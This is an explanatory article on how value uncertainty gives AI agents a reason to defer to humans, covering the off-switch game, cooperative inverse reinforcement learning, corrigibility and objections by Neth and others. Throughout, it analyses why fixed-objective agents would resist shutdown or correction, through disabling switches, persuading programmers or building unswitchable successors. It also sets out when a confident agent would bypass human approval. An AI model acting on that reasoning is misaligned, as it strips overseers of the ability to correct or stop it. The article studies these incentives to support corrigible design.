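# Value uncertainty as a reason for AI agents to defer to humans

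## What it means for an agent to defer, and what it can be unsure about

An AI agent, meaning any AI system that chooses actions, has value uncertainty when it spreads its belief over different possibilities for what the people it works for want. Since about 2016, a group of researchers around Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued that designers should build this uncertainty into AI agents on purpose. They argue that an agent that is unsure what a person wants can expect to do better by letting that person stop it. The proposal is part of wider work on how to keep AI systems open to correction once they are capable enough to prevent it.

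Suppose a household assistant, Robbie, has to find a hotel room for its owner, Harriet, who is travelling to a conference. (The names are Russell's; Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) describes Robbie as "a sort of Jetsons-esque butler".) One hotel near the venue still has rooms, but it is expensive. Robbie can book a room there, drop the idea, or propose the booking to Harriet and wait for her answer. Robbie does not know whether she would rather pay to stay near the venue or save the money.

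Suppose the booking is worth 40 to Harriet if she cares mostly about convenience and −50 if she cares mostly about cost, while no booking is worth 0. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and Robbie has two candidates for Harriet's. Suppose he gives the convenience one a probability of 60% and the cost one 40%. The expected utility of booking is the average of the two values weighted by their probabilities, 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 4. This is more than 0, so an agent that maximises expected utility and can only book or not book will book.

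The 60% and 40% are Robbie's prior, its probabilities before it sees a piece of evidence. Suppose Robbie then sees Harriet take the bus across town when a taxi was waiting, which a cost-minded Harriet would do 80% of the time and a convenience-minded one 30%. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching figure (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18) and rescales the results to add up to one. The posterior, Robbie's probabilities after the evidence, is 64% for the cost-minded Harriet and 36% for the convenience-minded one. Booking now has an expected utility of 0.36 × 40 − 0.64 × 50 = −17.6, so Robbie decides not to book.

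That calculation used three assumptions, which together make up Robbie's value model: a list of candidate utility functions, a probability for each, and a guess at how Harriet would behave around buses under each one. The guess about buses is the easiest to overlook. If Harriet took the bus because taxis make her sick, the same calculation would leave Robbie more confident in a wrong answer.

### Why a fixed objective gives a reason to avoid shutdown

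Most AI research has left out this sort of doubt. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the usual design the standard model, in which people define the objective and the machine looks for actions it expects to achieve it. He traces the underlying idea of rationality back to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld proposed maximising the expected value of the outcome, and in the eighteenth Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging utility instead of money. In the twentieth, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern combined these ideas by showing that an agent acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function if its preferences meet certain consistency conditions, such as preferring A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C. A route planner that minimises travel time follows the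 standard model, and so does a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

Even a slightly wrong objective can cause trouble. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. We would want to switch such a robot off and fix it, which is easy with a vacuum cleaner.

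Switching off a more capable machine may not be easy, for a reason that Stephen Omohundro set out in 2008 and Russell later summarised in the line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. An agent whose objective is to fetch coffee will fetch none if someone switches it off, so any action that lowers the chance of shutdown raises the expected amount of coffee. If such an action is available and takes little effort, an agent that maximises expected utility takes it. The argument doesn't depend on a survival instinct, so it answers the common reply that a machine would resist shutdown only if someone had programmed it to value its own existence. Russell writes in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that death is not bad in itself for a coffee-fetching robot.

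Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, extend the reasoning from shutdown to changes in an agent's utility function. Suppose an agent maximises a utility function U, and its programmers realise that they should have given it a different one, U*. A future in which the agent keeps maximising U nearly always scores higher on U than one in which it switches to U*. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the change, even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it U*.

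There are exceptions to the incentive to resist shutdown. A utility function that rewards being off creates the opposite incentive, and an agent sent for coffee gains nothing by resisting if that would lose it more utility than the coffee provides. The argument also assumes that the agent has ways to avoid shutdown. Soares and colleagues grant that making a simple program halt at the press of a button is straightforward. The difficulty begins when the agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building other agents that have no button. The argument is therefore about what follows from maximising a fixed utility function well, and how closely any actual system fits that description is a separate, empirical question.

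### Facts, wants and what is right

Robbie could be unsure about three different things. It could be unsure of the facts, such as whether the hotel's reception closes before Harriet's flight lands. It could be unsure what Harriet wants. Or it could be unsure what is right, such as whether she ought to spend the money at all when it comes out of an account she shares with a partner who is saving for something else. Robbie might know everything about the hotel and Harriet's tastes and still not know whether she ought to spend the money.

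According to Russell, AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine cannot be certain of the state of the world or the effects of its actions. They built probability into their systems but still assumed that the objective was perfectly known. The formal work on deference drops that assumption and has the agent assign probabilities to utility functions that might describe the human. The agent can therefore be unsure what a person wants, but it assigns no probabilities to moral theories. If the evidence convinced it that the person wanted to ruin a neighbour, the basic two-player model would give it no reason to hold back.

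Russell sees this problem. Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible*, a critical review of his 2019 book, quotes him rejecting the simplest design, a robot loyal only to its owner, because the owner may not "give a fig for the preferences of others". He counts the preferences of evil individuals among the open questions about machines that affect more than one person. Including other people's preferences would help the neighbour, but it would not help answer what is right, unless one thinks that rightness just is the satisfaction of preferences, suitably added up.

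The models separate facts from wants less cleanly than the example does. The off-switch game, the smallest model of deference, represents all of the robot's uncertainty with one unknown number, the utility of the proposed action to the human. Robbie may be unsure of that number because it does not know Harriet's tastes or has not heard about the building site next door. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes that even a robot that knows a person's utility function exactly may lack some fact that she has, and may be heading for what she knows to be a disaster. Ignorance of facts can therefore also be a reason to defer.

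For uncertainty to give an agent a reason to defer, the agent must also be able to learn more about its objective. An agent that can never get more evidence may as well replace its range of beliefs with their average. With the prior above and no way to learn more, Robbie behaves exactly as if it were certain that the booking is worth 4. Both Russell and the off-switch paper make this point, and both note that the human is the exception, because the human's choices can give the agent new evidence.

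### Assistance games

An assistance game is a model in which a human and an agent share one utility function, the human's, and only the human knows what it is. Alan Fern, Sriraam Natarajan and co-workers presented a first version in 2007, with applications such as helping people with dementia. In the full treatment, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), a user picks a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the user does, but not the goal. It updates its probabilities for each goal by Bayes' rule and takes whatever action it expects to save the user the most effort, which may be no action. In two game-like environments and a folder-navigation task on a desktop computer, the assistant cut users' effort substantially.

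A year later, Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" for an agent that cooperates with what its makers regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist. They did not think uncertainty about utility would be enough to make an agent corrigible, for a reason discussed below.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, joined the two lines of work in 2016. It is named after inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone's behaviour and infers the reward function (roughly, utility step by step) that would explain it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a game with two players, a human and a robot (their word for the agent). At the start, chance draws a parameter θ, which fixes the reward function, from a prior that both players know. The human sees θ and the robot does not. At each step, both players observe the state of the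 world, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair in which the robot acts only on the current state and its current beliefs about θ.

Fern and colleagues had treated the human as a part of the environment whose behavior provides clues. In CIRL the human is a player who knows that the robot is learning, which changes what she should do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers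 staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that began with every θ equally likely and assumed she was working alone would conclude only that θ is below 0.5, estimate it at 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 afterwards. The shared payoff is enough to make her teaching and the robot's learning worthwhile, without either being programmed in.

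In the same example, what the robot should infer depends on what it believes about the human, since a pair of staples from a teacher is different evidence from a pair from someone who just needs staples. This is still true under current definitions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a human and a robot take turns placing blocks towards a target shape that only the human knows. How much one placement should change the robot's beliefs depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted another shape.

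The off-switch game, released as a preprint in 2016 and presented at a conference in 2017, applied this framework to shutdown. Its main result is that an agent unsure of a rational human's preferences does better, in expectation, by letting her control its off switch. Russell then presented the programme to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019) as three principles, which Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

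Under the first principle, the agent has no doubt about its goal. Russell writes that a robot built to solve a CIRL game is "sure it wants to maximize human values", and equally sure that it does not know exactly what they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise describe a fixed objective, to optimise reward for the human. They need one because a robot that simply copied the reward function of an owner who wants coffee would learn to want coffee for itself. An assistance-game agent therefore has a fixed objective, and it learns from evidence what that objective requires. Soares and colleagues argued in 2015 that such an agent may readily revise its view of what people want and still resist when its programmers try to correct the rule by which it forms that view.

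### Deferring, obeying, asking and being unable to resist

In the off-switch game, an agent defers when it proposes an action, lets the human approve or stop it, and abides by the answer. In the hotel case, Robbie shows Harriet the booking and does nothing further until she replies. Several related kinds of behaviour look similar from the outside.

Obeying means carrying out a command. If Harriet says "book the cheapest room", an obedient Robbie books it, even if it is thirty kilometres from the venue. In assistance games, Russell treats commands as evidence about preferences, just as he does choices, requests and even inaction. A Robbie designed this way would usually do as Harriet says, because people usually ask for what they want. But it might conclude that she had not looked at a map, and book something closer without telling her. To defer, Robbie would instead have to suggest the closer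 hotel to her and accept a no.

An agent that asks for information still makes the decision itself, so asking is different from deferring. For example, the CIRL robot that asks what the coffee machine's steam button is for is not deferring. Robbie could likewise ask Harriet how much she minds a long walk and then book as it sees fit. In lecture slides, Russell lists deferring to the human, asking permission, and allowing shutdown as separate behaviours among the optimal solutions of an assistance game.

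An agent that cannot resist may still have no disposition to defer. A well-guarded off switch stops a machine whatever the machine's motives, for as long as the guard holds. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a system cleverer than its designers may find a gap they missed. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) builds the distinction into the rules of a successor to the off-switch game. At each step the agent either acts alone or submits its action to a human, who may allow it or step in. If the agent acts alone, the human cannot override it. Overman and Bayati left that power out deliberately, so that any safety in the model has to come from the agent's incentive to submit.

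Deferring is also a good deal narrower than corrigibility. Soares and colleagues set four conditions for a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, including when it builds new systems or modifies itself.

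An agent that defers on a single decision meets only part of the first condition. It could still choose which proposals Harriet sees and describe the expensive hotel very favorably, and her approval would mean less than it seems to.

Robbie has a reason to take even this limited step only if showing Harriet the booking and abiding by her answer has a higher expected utility than the better of what Robbie can do alone, booking or dropping the idea. The incentive to defer, written Δ, is the first expected utility minus the second. Both depend on Robbie's own probabilities, even if those are inaccurate.

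## The off-switch game: why doubt gives a reason to defer

The off-switch game models Robbie's decision about the hotel in a form simple enough to solve on paper. Robbie moves first and can carry out its planned action, switch itself off, or defer to Harriet, whose answer ends the game.

Let U be the action's value to Harriet, which she knows and Robbie does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of switching off at 0, which is harmless because only differences between outcomes affect the choice. The two players share one payoff:

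| Robbie's choice | Payoff if Harriet would allow the action | Payoff if Harriet would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | U | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defers | U | 0 |

In the game, acting alone represents any way of bypassing human oversight, and disabling the switch is only the most obvious one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the game to the prisoner's dilemma, a deliberately simple model of messier situations. They suggest that, at the extreme, Harriet could stand for the human race and Robbie for all AI systems together.

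To work out Δ, Robbie has to predict what Harriet will do. Write π(U) for the probability that she allows an action worth U to her, and E[…] for an average weighted by Robbie's own probabilities. Deferring yields U when she allows the action and 0 when she stops it, so its expected utility is E[π(U) × U]. Alone, Robbie expects E[U] from acting and 0 from switching off, and would pick the larger. Therefore:

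Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

### Deriving Theorem 1

Suppose Harriet allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the rational policy. Deferring then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, and Robbie can compare this with the payoff from each option it could take alone.

Deferring and acting alone lead to the same result unless the action is bad for Harriet, in which case acting alone harms her and deferring does not. The advantage of deferring is therefore the expected loss it avoids, which is the probability that U is negative multiplied by the average size of the loss in those cases.

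Deferring and switching off lead to the same result unless the action is good, in which case deferring secures a benefit that switching off loses. The expected advantage of deferring over switching off is therefore the probability that U is positive multiplied by the average gain in those cases.

Δ measures deferring against the better of the two solo options, so it equals the smaller of these two advantages:

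Δ = min{ Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] }

Neither quantity can be negative, so Δ is never below 0, and Robbie never does worse in expectation by deferring to a rational human. If Robbie gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, both quantities are above 0, and deferring is strictly the best choice. These two results make up Theorem 1.

With Robbie's original numbers (40 with probability 60%, −50 with probability 40%), the expected gain kept is 24 and the expected loss avoided is 20, so Δ is 20. Deferring is worth 24, while booking outright is worth 4. After the bus ride, Robbie would drop the idea if acting alone, but deferring is still worth 0.36 × 40 = 14.4 because Harriet might want the room. Doubt can therefore lead an overcautious agent to ask about a plan it would otherwise drop, as well as stop a rash agent from acting on its own.

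### How much doubt, and about what

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Sven Neth (2025) retells Russell's version of the hotel case, in which Robbie thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −40 to 60. Booking has an expected utility of 10, the midpoint. If Robbie defers, there is a 60% chance that Harriet approves, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. That is 8 more than booking without asking, so Δ is 8.

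Neth then makes Robbie more confident by moving the range to between −10 and 90. Booking is now worth 40. There is a 90% chance that Harriet would approve, and the average value in those cases is 45, so deferring is worth 40.5. Robbie still has a reason to ask, but Δ has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

A bell-shaped (normal) belief behaves in much the same way, except that it has no end points, so Robbie never entirely rules out that the booking is bad. For a mean m above 0 and a standard deviation s, which measures how widely the belief spreads around its mean, the expected loss avoided works out as:

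Δ = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

Here φ(m/s) is the height of the standard bell curve at m/s, and Φ(−m/s) is the probability that U is below 0. The formula gives these values:

| Mean of Robbie's belief | Standard deviation | Probability that the booking is bad | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.3% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 20 | 30.9% | 3.96 |
| 10 | 40 | 40.1% | 11.45 |
| 40 | 20 | 2.3% | 0.17 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the same two tendencies, with Δ rising as the bell curve widens and falling as its mean moves away from 0 in either direction. Their theorem guarantees only that Δ is above 0, and Δ can be tiny. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, it is about one ten-millionth. An agent with that belief still prefers to ask, but almost any inconvenience in asking would outweigh the preference.

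They link more uncertainty to a stronger incentive to defer, which is true of bell curves with a fixed mean but not of uncertainty in general. Suppose Robbie thinks the booking is worth somewhere between 5 and 205, with every value equally likely. That range is twice as wide as Russell's, yet Δ is 0, because Robbie is sure that Harriet would say yes. Doubt gives a reason to defer only if it includes doubt about whether the action is good or bad for her, so an agent could be very unsure how much people will like a plan and still see no reason to ask before going ahead.

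### Why a human is not a lightning strike

Lightning can switch a robot off just as Harriet can. Why should the robot fit a lightning rod but leave her switch alone?

Suppose that Russell's range is still −40 to 60, but Harriet is replaced by a faulty fuse that cuts the power 40% of the time, whatever Robbie is doing. The booking goes through in the other 60% of cases, and its average value in those cases is still 10 because the power cuts don't depend on its value. Leaving the fuse in place is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 from bypassing it and booking. Harriet also stops the booking 40% of the time, but deferring to her is worth 18 because the bookings she stops are worth −20 on average.

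The fuse and Harriet intervene equally often, so the whole difference of 12 arises because her decision depends on U. More generally, if the probability of a stop does not depend on U, waiting is worth some fraction of E[U], which never exceeds the larger of E[U] and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore stress that the robot must model the human as someone who chooses according to what she wants. If its value model treated her as just another part of the environment, it would have no positive incentive to leave the switch working.

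### What happens when the agent is certain

Suppose Robbie is sure that the booking is worth exactly u. According to Corollary 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, deferring is then optimal only if Harriet is rational. The formula they print for this case appears to have its two lines swapped. As printed, it could never give a negative Δ, however badly Harriet chose, and the corollary would not follow. The result is easy to derive directly from the definition of Δ.

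If u is positive, the best Robbie can do alone is to book, which is worth u. Deferring is worth π(u) × u, since Harriet allows the booking with probability π(u). The difference is:

Δ = −u × (1 − π(u)), when u is above 0

This is negative unless she is certain to approve. If u is negative, the best Robbie can do alone is to drop the idea, which is worth 0, and deferring is again worth π(u) × u:

Δ = u × π(u), when u is below 0

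Since u is negative here, this is below 0 unless she is certain to refuse. So a certain agent never gains by deferring. The best it can reach is a tie, and only if Harriet is sure to give the answer it already believes to be right. For example, if Robbie is certain that the booking is worth 10 and thinks there is a 5% chance that she will refuse it by mistake, deferring is worth 9.5 and Robbie books without asking. (The derivation requires her to be right only about this one proposal, which is a little weaker than being rational in general.)

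An agent that is indifferent between deferring and acting on its own can't be relied on to defer, because even a small penalty for deferring would change its choice. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, change the game so that the human first sends the agent examples of her choices, from which it estimates her utility function. They prove the earlier results again in this setting, then add a penalty for each message. With any such penalty, an agent that is certain of her utility never defers, even if she is perfectly rational. An uncertain agent defers to a rational human only when the expected benefit covers the penalty.

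Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which an agent learned from 30 slightly noisy choices and then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. They compared four ways of learning from the choices. Three kept a full range of possible utility functions, and agents using them deferred some of the time. The fourth kept only the single most probable function, as an ordinary neural network trained on the same data would. Agents using it never deferred, because this method discarded their uncertainty even though their evidence was just as limited. The researchers conclude that designers should avoid models that provide no measure of uncertainty. The simulations involved one artificial task and agents built to maximise expected utility, so they illustrate the theorem but do not test it on the kind of AI systems that companies deploy.

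### The argument in premises

The argument for deference can now be set out in full:

1. The agent's only objective is to maximise the human's utility.
2. The agent thinks that the proposed action may be good for her and may be bad for her.
3. The agent believes that she will stop the action exactly when it is bad for her.
4. Asking costs nothing and does not alter what the action is worth to her.
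5. The agent has no other way to find out more before it chooses.
6. The agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility by its own probabilities.
7. Therefore, the agent defers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarize this by saying that the incentive has two sources, the agent's uncertainty about the person's preferences and its assumption that the person acts on them effectively. These correspond to premises 2 and 3, which both concern what the agent believes. If Robbie wrongly thinks that Harriet never makes mistakes, it will defer to her mistakes, and if it wrongly thinks she is muddled, it may override a sound refusal.

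Even a small departure from premise 4 can change what Robbie does. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the last room sells while Harriet is in a meeting and cannot reply. With Russell's range, the value of deferring falls from 18 to 17.64, which is still far better than booking. With the more confident range, it falls from 40.5 to 39.69. Booking at once is worth 40, so Robbie does that instead. Neth's worry about this premise is that the proposal itself could change what Harriet wants. An agent that works to satisfy her preferences might then find it easier to shift them towards whatever it can most readily provide, and an off switch would not prevent that.

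Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the fifth premise an important limitation. An agent with another source of evidence may do better to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to a theorem about the value of information. Under this theorem, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms traces the idea back to Leonard Savage's work in 1954 and to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey left unpublished in the 1920s.

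The hotel case shows how the proof works. Using Russell's range, Robbie can group the possibilities by how Harriet would answer and calculate how much each group contributes to the expected utility of each act.

| Act | Harriet would approve (60%) | Harriet would refuse (40%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 0.4 × (−20) = −8 | 10 |
| Drop the idea | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Robbie has to choose now, it must pick one row, and the best row total is 10. If it can hear the answer first, it can pick the best entry in each column, 18 for approval and 0 for refusal, for a total of 18. Choosing column by column never gives less than the best single row, because Robbie could pick the same row in every column. It gives strictly more unless one act is best in every column. This holds for any number of acts and possible answers.

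The theorem also explains why doubt gave no incentive to defer when the range was 5 to 205. Information has value only when it could change the decision, and Harriet's answer could not change it in that case.

Skyrms points out that the proof assumes that gathering the evidence doesn't change the situation. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it earlier to check. The proof also assumes the decision-maker is certain that it will respond to the evidence properly, by updating its probabilities with Bayes' rule (conditionalization) and then choosing the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner of Khan, the *Star Trek* villain, who expects a mindworm to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner would be right to refuse the experiment,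 even if it were free.

In Good's theorem, an agent that looks at evidence keeps all its options, but in the off-switch game, an agent that defers gives up the option of going ahead after a refusal. If the human always answers correctly, the agent would never want that option, so deferring is equivalent to looking at evidence. Neth shows that the two can differ when the human's signals may mislead.

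### Agents that would rather not learn

Neth first objects that an AI agent may not value learning at all, because it may not satisfy the conditions of Good's theorem. He gives three possible reasons.

An agent might give extra weight to bad outcomes, as in the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. Such an agent values a gamble by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight smaller than its probability. In a simple version, the weight is the probability squared. Suppose Robbie follows that rule, and the booking is worth 50 with probability 80% and −50 otherwise. The worst outcome is −50, and the improvement to 50 is worth 100, so booking has a value of −50 + 0.8² × 100 = 14.

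Now suppose Robbie can look at Harriet's past bookings for free. If she would dislike the hotel, there is a 50% chance that the bookings will suggest this. If she would like it, there is a 25% chance that they will wrongly suggest she would dislike it. If they suggest that she would dislike it, the probability that she would like it falls to two-thirds. Robbie's rule then values booking at about −5.6, so it does not book. Robbie can foresee this before looking. Looking leads to 50 with probability 60%, to 0 with probability 30%, and to −50 with probability 10%, which the rule values at −50 + 0.9² × 50 + 0.6² × 50 = 8.5. That is less than 14, the value of booking without looking, so Robbie refuses to look. Neth explains the pattern by the special weight that such agents give to the risk of misleading evidence, which here would lead Robbie to reject a hotel that Harriet would have liked. An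 ordinary expected utility maximiser with the same beliefs would book whatever it saw, so looking would make no difference to it.

An agent might also have too little information to settle on precise probabilities, and Neth notes that some researchers favour building AI systems that work with ranges instead. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing decision theories for them, though they add that much depends on how one treats a sequence of choices. Imagine that Harriet marks hotels in her guidebook with a cross, and Robbie has no idea whether a cross means "book" or "avoid". It gives a 60% chance that she would like this hotel, where a good booking is worth 50 and a bad one −50, so booking is worth 10. If Robbie looks, then whether or not it finds a cross, its probability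 that she would like the hotel will range from 0 to 1, because it doesn't know what crosses mean. An agent that judges each act by the worst probability in its range would then drop the booking and end up with 0. Since it values booking without looking at 10, it would rather not look.

Finally, an agent might doubt that it will update correctly, and Neth thinks advanced agents will have good reason to. Exact conditionalization is NP-hard, and so is approximating it, which means that no known method does either efficiently in every case. An agent is also a physical system that can fail, and a sufficiently capable one would know that. Neth argues that any probability of such a failure, however small, leads to some situation in which maximising expected utility requires turning down free information.

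The two objections from unusual decision rules don't apply to the off-switch game if Harriet's answer is always correct. Deferring then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is not, so whatever U turns out to be, deferring is at least as good as booking or dropping the idea. An agent can prefer such an option without maximising expected utility or having precise probabilities. The risk-weighting Robbie values deferring to an infallible Harriet at 0.8² × 50 = 32 and booking at 14. For the Robbie with the guidebook, the values are 30 and 10. These agents have a reason to avoid learning only when the answer might mislead them.

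Doubt about updating is different, because it can matter even if Harriet never errs. In a note, Neth distinguishes a version of the game in which her decision takes effect automatically from one in which the agent hears it and then chooses what to do. Robbie's reasoning makes no difference if her switch cuts the power, but if Robbie has to interpret her refusal and act on it, it may worry about getting it backwards. With Russell's range, each percentage point of probability that Robbie gives to a reversal lowers the value of deferring by 0.26, so Robbie would book outright if it put that probability above about 31%. With a more confident belief, a much smaller probability would be enough.

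An anonymous referee suggested to Neth that if agents with these decision rules are risky, people could choose not to build them. Neth finds this reasonable, but replies that many people are themselves sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and may want AI agents that act on their behalf to share those attitudes. He considers it a significant drawback if safety rules that out.

Some of that downside looks avoidable. In the off-switch game, U is the value of the whole proposal to Harriet, including its risks, so her dislike of a gamble can lower U even if the agent averages over U in the ordinary way. But she may also want the agent to be cautious about its own guesses at what she likes, and an agent that simply maximises expected utility could not be cautious in that way. Choosing that decision rule also doesn't help with doubt about updating, because a designer cannot guarantee that a machine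 never miscalculates, and making the agent certain of its own reliability would only give it a false belief.

Neth says there is no good reason to think that failures to defer would be rare, though he expects some readers to say so. He adds that even one could be catastrophic if the agent could make irreversible changes.

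## When the human errs or knows less than the agent

In the off-switch game, Robbie defers because it believes that Harriet will stop a booking exactly when the booking is bad for her. Real people press the wrong button, misread proposals, and decide without knowing everything their assistants know. An agent that expects this has less reason to let them decide. How much less depends on which mistakes it expects and how much harm they would do.

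### Noisy rationality and Theorem 2

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible person as noisily rational. She chooses the better option more often than not, and her mistakes are likelier when little is at stake. The probability that she allows an action worth U to her is:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The number β measures how error-prone Harriet is. When β is near 0, she is almost never wrong, and as β grows, her answers approach a coin toss. With a β of 10, she wrongly refuses a booking worth 40 to her about 2% of the time and a booking worth 5 about 38% of the time.

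Suppose that Robbie's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ (m and s in the formula above for a rational human). Theorem 2 splits the incentive to defer into two terms:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

C is the event that Harriet corrects Robbie, by refusing a booking it would have made alone or approving one it would have dropped. π′, the slope of π, is how fast her chance of approving rises as the booking gets better for her.

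The proof uses the fact that if U is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then E[U × f(U)] = μ × E[f(U)] + σ² × E[f′(U)] for a smooth function f. When μ is positive, Robbie acting alone would book, with an expected value of μ. Deferring has an expected value of E[π(U) × U], which equals μ × E[π] + σ² × E[π′]. The advantage of deferring is therefore σ² × E[π′] − μ × (1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that Harriet refuses. The proof for negative μ works the same way.

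The term |μ| × Pr(C) is what Robbie would expect to lose if the person's corrections were unrelated to U. The other term is what Robbie gains because they do depend on U. It includes σ² because such corrections help only an agent that doesn't already know U, and it includes the average slope because a person whose answers barely depend on U gives Robbie little information about it. For a noisily rational person, the average slope equals E[π × (1 − π)] / β, so it is small if she is very error-prone or if Robbie can predict her answer whatever U is. If she were more likely to approve worse bookings, the average slope would be negative and Robbie would never defer to her.

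Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler an off switch. Something may well be wrong with the car's driving, but a toddler could hardly work out what. Suppose the car's belief about the value of driving on has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and the toddler has a β of 100. The toddler would let a drive worth 50 continue 62% of the time and a drive worth −50 continue 38% of the time. The expected loss from random corrections is 50 × 0.378 = 18.9. The probability that the toddler lets the drive continue rises by an average of only about 0.002 per unit of value, so the gain from informative corrections is only 0.06, and Δ is −18.8.

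If an adult with a β of 5 is in the passenger seat, Δ is about −0.003. The car still has no reason to offer the switch, but offering it would be only slightly worse than not offering it. If snow then covered the car's cameras and raised its standard deviation to 60, Δ for the same adult would be 6.6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the boundary between deferring and not deferring for this kind of human. It has a simple formula. Deferring is the best choice exactly when:

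2 × β × |μ| < σ²

To see why, suppose again that μ is positive. Deferring and acting lead to different results only when Harriet refuses, so Δ is the average of −U times her chance of refusing, 1 / (1 + e^(U/β)). Multiplying that chance by the bell curve for U gives a function that is symmetrical around 0, times e^(kU), where k = μ/σ² − 1/(2β). If k is 0, the gains lost to wrong refusals cancel the losses avoided by right ones. If k is below 0, the avoided losses are larger than the lost gains and Δ is positive, which gives the condition.

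With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, Robbie defers to anyone whose β is below 20. Someone with a β of 20 would refuse a booking worth 20 to her 27% of the time. If the mean rises to 40, the limit falls to 5, and someone at that limit would refuse the same booking less than 2% of the time. An agent that strongly expects its plan to be good therefore defers only to people who almost never make a consequential mistake. An agent with a mean of exactly 0 has no preference of its own and defers to anyone whose answers are at all informative.

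### How many mistakes are too many

A simpler model of error gives a threshold that works for beliefs of any shape. Suppose that Harriet's answer is wrong with probability ε, whatever is at stake. Let G and L be the expected gain and the expected loss from Theorem 1, each already weighted by its probability. Acting alone is worth G − L. If Robbie defers, Harriet lets through a share 1 − ε of the gain and a share ε of the loss, so deferring is worth (1 − ε) × G − ε × L. The difference is L − ε × (G + L), and deferring beats acting only when:

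ε < L / (G + L)

(An agent that would drop the plan if left alone compares deferring with 0 instead, and its threshold is G / (G + L).)

With Russell's range of −40 to 60, G is 18 and L is 8, so Robbie defers as long as Harriet errs less than 8/26, or about 31%, of the time. If Robbie is more confident, with a range of −10 to 90, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, and the threshold falls to 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. Neth works out the second case and concludes that Robbie will book without asking if he expects Harriet to err more often than that. Any chance of error, however small, would stop a sufficiently confident Robbie from deferring.

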